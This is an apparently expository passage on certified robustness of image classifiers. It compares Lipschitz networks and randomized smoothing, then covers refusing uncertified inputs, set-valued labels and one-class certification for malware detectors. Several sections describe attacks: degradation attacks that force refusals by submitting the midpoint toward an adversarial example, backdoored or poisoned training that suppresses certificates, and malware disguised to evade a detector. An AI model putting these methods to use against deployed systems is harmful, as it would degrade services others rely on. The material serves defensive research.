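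Testing on a randomly chosen subset doesn't bias the figure, but it does make it less certain. With 100 images, each image changes the figure by one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 12 points at 95% confidence for 100 images, compared with 5.5 for 500 and 0.5 for all 50,000. If two methods are tested on the same subset, researchers can reduce this uncertainty by comparing the results image by image.

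Lipschitz methods need most of their computation during training. The largest LipNeXt network has two billion parameters, and each pass through the ImageNet training set took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors. Smoothing can start from existing networks, but each prediction with a guarantee requires thousands of extra runs.

### Results in 2026

The next table shows recent results in the ℓ2 norm, with accuracies in percent. The LipNeXt results date from January 2026 and the smoothing results from September 2025. Lai and colleagues presented BRONet in 2025 and built its layers from reflections, which preserve distances. The BRONet figures come from Hu and colleagues, who do not state how many test images they used for the deterministic results. For those results, the last column therefore shows the size of the standard test set.

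| Data and radius | Classifier | Clean accuracy | VRA | Guarantee | Extra data or networks | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | Deterministic | None | 10,000 |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | Deterministic | None | 10,000 |
| | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | Deterministic | Generated images | 10,000 |
| | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7 | 81.7 | Deterministic | Generated images | 10,000 |
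| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7 | 55.8 | Deterministic | Generated images | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2 | 62.8 | Probabilistic | Pretrained denoiser | 500 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | Deterministic | Generated images | 50,000 |
| | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0 | 41.2 | Deterministic | None | 50,000 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 74 | Probabilistic | Pretrained denoiser and classifier | 100 |
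| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0 | 22.4 | Deterministic | None | 50,000 |
| | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 64 | Probabilistic | Pretrained denoiser and classifier | 100 |

The generated images come from diffusion models and help because large networks otherwise overfit. Hu and colleagues found that without these images, clean accuracy kept rising as LipNeXt grew, but VRA fell.

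### Which rows can be ranked

Comparisons are safest between results that differ only in the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 2.6 points when both are trained without generated images and by 3.4 points when both are trained with them. Part of that lead comes from LipNeXt's larger size, since both BRONet networks have 68 million parameters. Without generated images, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters reached 71.2%, only 0.6 points above BRONet.

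Ignoring the extra data would reverse the ranking of BRONet and LipNeXt. BRONet with generated images has a VRA of 78.3%, about five points higher than LipNeXt without them. On ImageNet, LipNeXt leads even without generated images, but only by half a point and with more than 20 times as many parameters.

A ranking of networks is also different from a ranking of methods. The original 2021 network with Cayley layers, an older layer type, had a VRA of 61.4%. In a later comparison that used a larger network, newer training methods and generated images, Cayley layers reached 77.7%. All seven layer types in that comparison scored between 76.4% and 78.3%, so most of the earlier differences probably came from how researchers had trained the networks.

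Small differences between published tables deserve little weight, because figures can change when one paper copies them from another. For the SLL network, Hu and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 73.3% and a VRA of 64.8%. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* gives the same clean accuracy but a VRA of 65.8%. Among smoothing methods, the earlier SmoothAdv scores 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' network scores 62.8%, a difference of three images if both were tested on 500. But SmoothAdv's figure at a radius of 0.25 is 74.9%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of images out of 500, so the two methods were probably tested on different sets.

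Rows with different guarantees can sometimes be ranked too, even at different radii. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier's VRA is 62.8% at radius 0.5, so it must be at least 62.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). LipNeXt's VRA at 108/255 is 55.8%. The seven-point gap is larger than the 5.5-point allowance for 500 test images, so the smoothed classifier ranks higher at that radius. At 36/255 the order is reversed, because LipNeXt's VRA of 81.7% is above the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy of 75.2%, which its VRA cannot exceed. Their curves therefore cross between these two radii.

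On ImageNet, smoothing has a much higher VRA than LipNeXt. Its VRA of 74% at a radius of 0.5 exceeds even LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0%, and would still do so with 12 points subtracted for the small test set. At a radius of 1, the gap in VRA is more than 40 points.

Much of this gap may come from the networks each method allows. The smoothed classifier uses a pretrained transformer, a network built around a mechanism called attention. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by Lipschitz methods at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt must learn ImageNet from scratch under a strict limit on how fast its outputs can change. The comparison is still valid for someone choosing between the two finished systems, if they can accept the smoothed classifier's probabilistic guarantee and thousands of runs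 per prediction.

The CIFAR-10 rows can't be ranked against the 64.41% that MTL-IBP reached in *CTBENCH* at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The corners of that ℓ∞ ball are at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43 from its center, just beyond the 108/255 radius of the table's deterministic figures, so those figures give no lower bound on VRA at that ℓ∞ radius. An ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 covers the whole ball, so the smoothed classifier's VRA at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is at least 62.8%. It could still be above or below 64.41%.

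## What if uncertified inputs are rejected?

Besides scoring a labelled test set, a certifier can check each input a deployed classifier receives, and the system can refuse to answer when the check fails. This makes wrong answers rarer, but attackers can cause refusals instead, and VRA at the usual radius no longer bounds how much they can achieve.

### Certifying each input in use

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal and colleagues distinguish two uses of a certifier. Post-training certification runs it on a labelled dataset to estimate VRA. Inference-time certification runs it on every new input, for which nobody knows the true label. The system then returns

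F⊥(x) = F(x) if C(x) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ stands for a refusal. The check has to be fast, which favours Lipschitz certificates over solvers and sampling.

The GloRo networks that Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021 treat ⊥ as one more class with its own score. If the predicted class is j, the score of ⊥ is the largest value of

fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

among the other classes i, where Kᵢ limits how fast the score of class i can change. Take scores of 4.0 for "dog", 3.1 for "cat" and 1.0 for "bird", each changing by at most 1 per unit of distance. At ε = 0.3, ⊥ scores 3.1 + 0.6 = 3.7, so the network answers "dog". At ε = 0.5, ⊥ scores 4.1 and the network refuses. Because ⊥ is never the correct label in training, the network learns to avoid refusals as well as mistakes.

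VRA is the share of unaltered inputs that the system accepts and answers correctly. In the example with 1,000 test points, the system answers 600 correctly and 40 wrongly, and refuses 360. The VRA of 60% doesn't show how the other 40% are split between wrong answers and refusals, so the refusal rate and the precision on certified points need to be reported separately.

Two networks in *Relaxing Local Robustness* rejected almost the same share of test images but differed in accuracy on the images they accepted. One classified CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It rejected 64.0% of the images and had a VRA of 28.1%, so about 78% of its accepted answers were correct. The other classified Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It rejected 63.9% and had a VRA of 22.4%, so about 62% of its accepted answers were correct.

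Whether to refuse uncertified inputs depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) argues that abstaining is less harmful than a wrong answer in many safety-critical applications. In the 1,000-point example, refusing uncertified inputs prevents 180 wrong answers but also withholds 180 correct ones. On unaltered inputs, this is worthwhile only if a refusal is less than half as bad as a wrong answer. Refusing can have considerable drawbacks, because the system needs a fallback. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023) notes that a fallback usually adds expense, may need a human operator and may fail to produce any prediction.

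### What an accepted answer guarantees

An attacker moves an original input x by at most ε and submits the result, x′. The certifier receives only x′. If it certifies x′ at radius ε, the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε of x′. The original is one of those points, so F(x) = F(x′).

An accepted answer is therefore the one the classifier would have given to the original input. Mangal and colleagues prove that an accepted input is not an adversarial example. Their proof doesn't require the original input to have a certificate, and the system doesn't need access to the original.

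An accepted answer can therefore be wrong only if the classifier was already wrong about the original input. In the 1,000-point example, the classifier misclassifies 220 points, so an attacker can cause accepted, wrong answers on at most those 220 points, or 22% of the total.

That limit is well above the 4% of accepted, wrong answers on unaltered inputs, because an attacker can alter a misclassified input so that its wrong label passes the check. For example, if inputs are points on a line, ε = 1, and the classifier labels everything above 0 "dog" and the rest "cat", then a cat at 0.3 gets the label "dog" but no certificate. If the attacker moves it to 1.2, the boundary is more than 1 away, so the system accepts the wrong answer. The attacker may also be able to block correct answers, so a precision of 93.75% on unaltered inputs doesn't guarantee any level of precision under attack.

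The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds the limit. Moving a dog input from 1.5 to −1.2 produces the answer "cat" with a valid certificate, because the ball around −1.2 doesn't contain the original input.

### Attacks that cause refusals

A dog input that is 1.5 from the decision boundary has a certificate at ε = 1. An attacker who moves it to 0.6 from the boundary doesn't change the classifier's answer, but the system rejects the input because 0.6 is less than ε.

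Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, showed that such attacks work against leading certified defenses. They argue that any defense based on checking local robustness is too cautious, even if its certifier is complete. In the line example, if no real input lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the point 0.6 can only have come from a dog, since the nearest cat is 2.1 away. A complete certifier still rejects the point, even when the classifier correctly labels it "dog", because the label changes within the ball and the certifier has no information about where real inputs lie.

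A more precise certifier prevents only some rejections. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (2022) proposes combining quick approximate checks with an exact one, so that an autonomous system doesn't use its fail-safe needlessly. In the 1,000-point example, an exact check would accept the 60 correct, robust points that the original certifier failed to certify. It would still reject the dog at 0.6, where local robustness fails.

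With any sound certifier, an attacker can force a refusal whenever the classifier is not robust out to 2ε at the original input x. Let z be a point within 2ε of x that gets a different label. The midpoint between x and z is within ε of both, so the ε-ball around it contains points with different labels and a sound certifier can't certify it. An attacker can therefore carry out a degradation attack by searching for an ordinary adversarial example within 2ε of x and submitting the point halfway to it.

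Attackers who can tamper with training have another way to cause refusals. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* describes networks with a hidden backdoor that the attacker triggers by adding a particular pattern to the input. On MNIST, the pattern reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 85 percentage points. The trend was similar when the attacker could only poison the training data. The backdoor is designed to leave accuracy and certified robustness on ordinary inputs unchanged, so measuring VRA on a clean test set does not reveal it.

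### A guarantee at twice the radius

For a certifier that uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, VRA at 2ε bounds how many correct answers an attacker can block. The certifier accepts an input at radius ε if its margin is greater than Lε, where L limits how fast the gap between any two scores can change. If an original input x has a margin above 2Lε, then any altered input x′ at most ε away has a margin above Lε, so the certifier accepts x′ and the model gives it the same label as x.

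1. The move reduces the winning class's lead over each rival by at most Lε.
2. At x′, the lead over every rival is therefore still greater than 2Lε − Lε = Lε.
3. The lead is positive, so the label is the same as at x. It is also greater than Lε, so the certifier accepts x′.

If the classifier was right about x, the system gives an accepted, correct answer at x′. The points that meet both conditions are exactly those that count towards VRA at 2ε. The midpoint argument supplies an upper limit, so

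VRA at 2ε ≤ accepted, correct answers under the worst attack ≤ true robust accuracy at 2ε.

Suppose an input has a margin of 0.9 and L = 2. An attack of size 0.2 leaves a margin of at least 0.5, which exceeds the certification threshold of 0.4, so the system still answers. An attack of size 0.3 could reduce the margin to 0.3, below the threshold of 0.6 for that size, so the system might refuse the attacked input even though it would have accepted the original.

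The lower bound also holds for interval bound propagation, because the ball of radius ε around x′ lies inside the ball of radius 2ε around x, and narrower input intervals never produce wider output bounds. With randomized smoothing, the exact radius shrinks by at most the distance between x and x′, but sampling can still cause a refusal if the radius at x′ is only just above ε. The lower bound isn't guaranteed for a solver with a time limit, because the solver might finish on x and run out of time on x′.

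Refusing inputs exchanges one risk for another. The next table uses the 1,000-point example and assumes a VRA of 45% at 2ε.

| | Answers everything, no attack | Answers everything, under attack | Refuses uncertified inputs, no attack | Refuses uncertified inputs, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 780 | At least 600 | 600 | At least 450 |
| Wrong answers | 220 | At most 400 | 40 | At most 220 |
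| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 360 | At most 550 |

Under attack, rejecting uncertified inputs lowers the guaranteed number of correct answers from 600 to 450, but it also lowers the maximum number of wrong answers from 400 to 220.

The doubled radius can change which classifier looks best. In the CIFAR-10 results from Hu and colleagues, CPL and AOL have almost the same VRA at 36/255. If both reject uncertified inputs and attackers can move an image by 36/255, the VRAs to compare are those at 72/255, where AOL leads by 8.4 points.

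Protection from refusals also requires more space between classes. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different predictions can both be robust at ε only if they are more than 2ε apart. At radius 2ε, they must be more than 4ε apart, which is about 0.125 for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Yang and colleagues found that the closest differently labelled training images are farther apart than that in CIFAR-10, but only 0.094 apart in SVHN. No classifier can label both of those SVHN images correctly and protect both from forced refusals at that limit.

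*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows that, in a statistical model with two classes, improving robustness worsens performance on unaltered inputs, no matter how a designer chooses which inputs to refuse. The paper's experiments on MNIST show the same trade-off with more classes.

One way to reduce refusals is to check at a smaller radius than the attacker's limit, ε. If the system checks at ε/2, any two accepted inputs within ε of each other have the same label, because their midpoint lies in both balls. An attacker therefore can't change the label of an accepted input without causing a refusal, but can move an input that would have been refused to a point where it is accepted with the wrong label. In the line example, a dog at 0.2 is too close to the boundary to pass a check at radius 0.5, but if it is moved by 1 to −0.8, it passes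 as a cat.

### Robust sets of labels

Other refusals occur because two classes are hard to tell apart, and confusing them may do little harm. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson let a network return a set of labels instead of refusing. A prediction is top-k robust if the set of k highest-scoring classes is the same throughout the ball.

Top-k robustness isn't always easier to achieve for a larger k. If three classes score 5, 2 and 1.9, and no gap can change by more than 1 within the ball, the top class stays first but the other two might swap places. The prediction is then top-1 robust but not top-2 robust. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K (RTK) robustness, for which the certifier has to find only one k between 1 and K where the prediction is top-k robust.

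For example, a satellite photograph might score 3.0 for "highway", 2.8 for "river" and 1.0 for "forest", and no allowed change to the photograph can shift the gap between any two scores by more than 0.5. "Highway" can't get a standard certificate because "river" is only 0.2 behind. But both lead "forest" by at least 1.8, so the network can return "highway or river" with a guarantee that no allowed change will add "forest" to the set.

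RTK VRA uses the largest k, up to K, for which the set of the network's top k classes is robust, and counts the point if that set contains the true label. If the photograph shows a river, the point counts even though the network's first choice was wrong.

The certificate doesn't depend on the true label, so a system can issue it for new inputs. Leino and Fredrikson contrast this with an earlier measure from Jia and colleagues, which tests whether the true label stays among the top k. That measure needs labelled data, so a system in use can't apply it to new inputs.

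The next table compares networks at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten land-use classes. RT3 and RT5 mean that K is 3 or 5. The score is the version of VRA that matches each guarantee, and the last column is the share of accepted answers or sets that were correct.

| Data | Guarantee | Score | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Standard | 74.9% | 20.4% | 94% |
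| | RT3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98% |
| | Related classes | 81.9% | 15.1% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 28.1% | 64.0% | 78% |
| | RT5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 82% |
| | Related classes | 32.3% | 59.9% | 81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 22.4% | 63.9% | 62% |
| | RT5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 50% |

The RT3 score of 90.8% on EuroSAT is higher than the standard network's clean accuracy of 86.2%, which is the upper limit on that network's standard VRA. A large enough K makes the score meaningless. With K = 10 on EuroSAT, every classifier would score 100%, because the set of all ten classes never changes and always contains the true label.

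A network that refuses fewer inputs can also make more mistakes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the RT5 network's refusal rate was 19 percentage points lower than the standard network's, but it gave an accepted answer that excluded the true label on 27.6% of test images, compared with 13.7% for the standard network.

Training for a relaxed guarantee might still improve standard robustness. On CIFAR-100, the RT5 network produced an ordinary top-1 certificate for 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected. But it may have lost certificates on other images, so only its standard VRA (K = 1) could show whether it had improved overall.

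### Groups of related classes

RTK robustness allows any classes to appear together in a top-k set, while affinity robustness requires all the classes in the set to belong to a single group from a permitted list. Affinity VRA counts a point if some robust top-k set meets this requirement and contains the true label.

EuroSAT suits this approach because its labels overlap. An image of a road through farmland is labelled "highway", but it also shows crops. The standard network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the RT3 network certified 72% of those, often with sets of classes that matched the scene. Leino and Fredrikson then let "highway" and "river" share a set with any other class, which gave a score of 79.8%. Also allowing the two crop classes to share a set raised the score to the 81.9% in the table.

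For CIFAR-100, the permitted groups were the dataset's 20 superclasses, each containing five related classes. About 22% of the RT5 network's certified sets didn't fit inside a superclass. Refusing those inputs would have raised its refusal rate from 56.2% to about 66%. A network trained for the superclass guarantee refused only 59.9%, so training with the groups led to fewer refusals than filtering by them afterwards.

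An affinity score depends on the groups as much as on the network. A single group containing every class would give a trivial 100%, as would a very large K. The increase from 74.9% to 81.9% on EuroSAT therefore reflects label changes that no longer count as failures, and doesn't mean that attackers can change fewer labels.

The same method can rule out particular mistakes. Leino and Fredrikson applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to certify regions in which the network can't switch to specified wrong answers. Their network scored 74.9% at a radius of 0.01. Each certificate needed one run, whereas earlier formal methods had taken hours.

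### One sensitive class

Sometimes only one kind of error matters to an attacker. A malware author wants a detector to classify the malware as harmless and has no reason to make harmless files look malicious. Researchers can then certify only the "malicious" predictions and report the share of malicious test files that are both detected and certified, as Chen and colleagues did for PDFs.

Certifying one class can be much easier than certifying both. Suppose a classifier labels a file "malicious" when a score g(x) is positive, and g is convex, so its graph never falls below any of its tangents. The score within distance ε of x is then at least g(x) − ε × (slope at x), so a "malicious" prediction holds for every distance below g(x)/slope. For g(x) = x² − 1 at x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, which gives a certified radius of 1.33, compared with a true distance to the boundary of 2.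 The tangent can't certify a "harmless" prediction, because that requires an upper bound on the score and the tangent gives only a lower bound.

A score computed on only one class can be far higher than the standard VRA. If a test set has 100 malicious and 900 harmless files, and the only certified predictions are 90 correct "malicious" ones, the one-class score is 90% (90 of 100) and the standard VRA is 9% (90 of 1,000).

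A one-class certificate, which covers only "malicious" predictions, also has limited use as a check on incoming files. Certificates computed on original malware show how often the detector will still raise the alarm after an attack. But when a disguised file arrives and the detector calls it harmless, only a certificate for that "harmless" prediction could show that the original would have been called harmless too.
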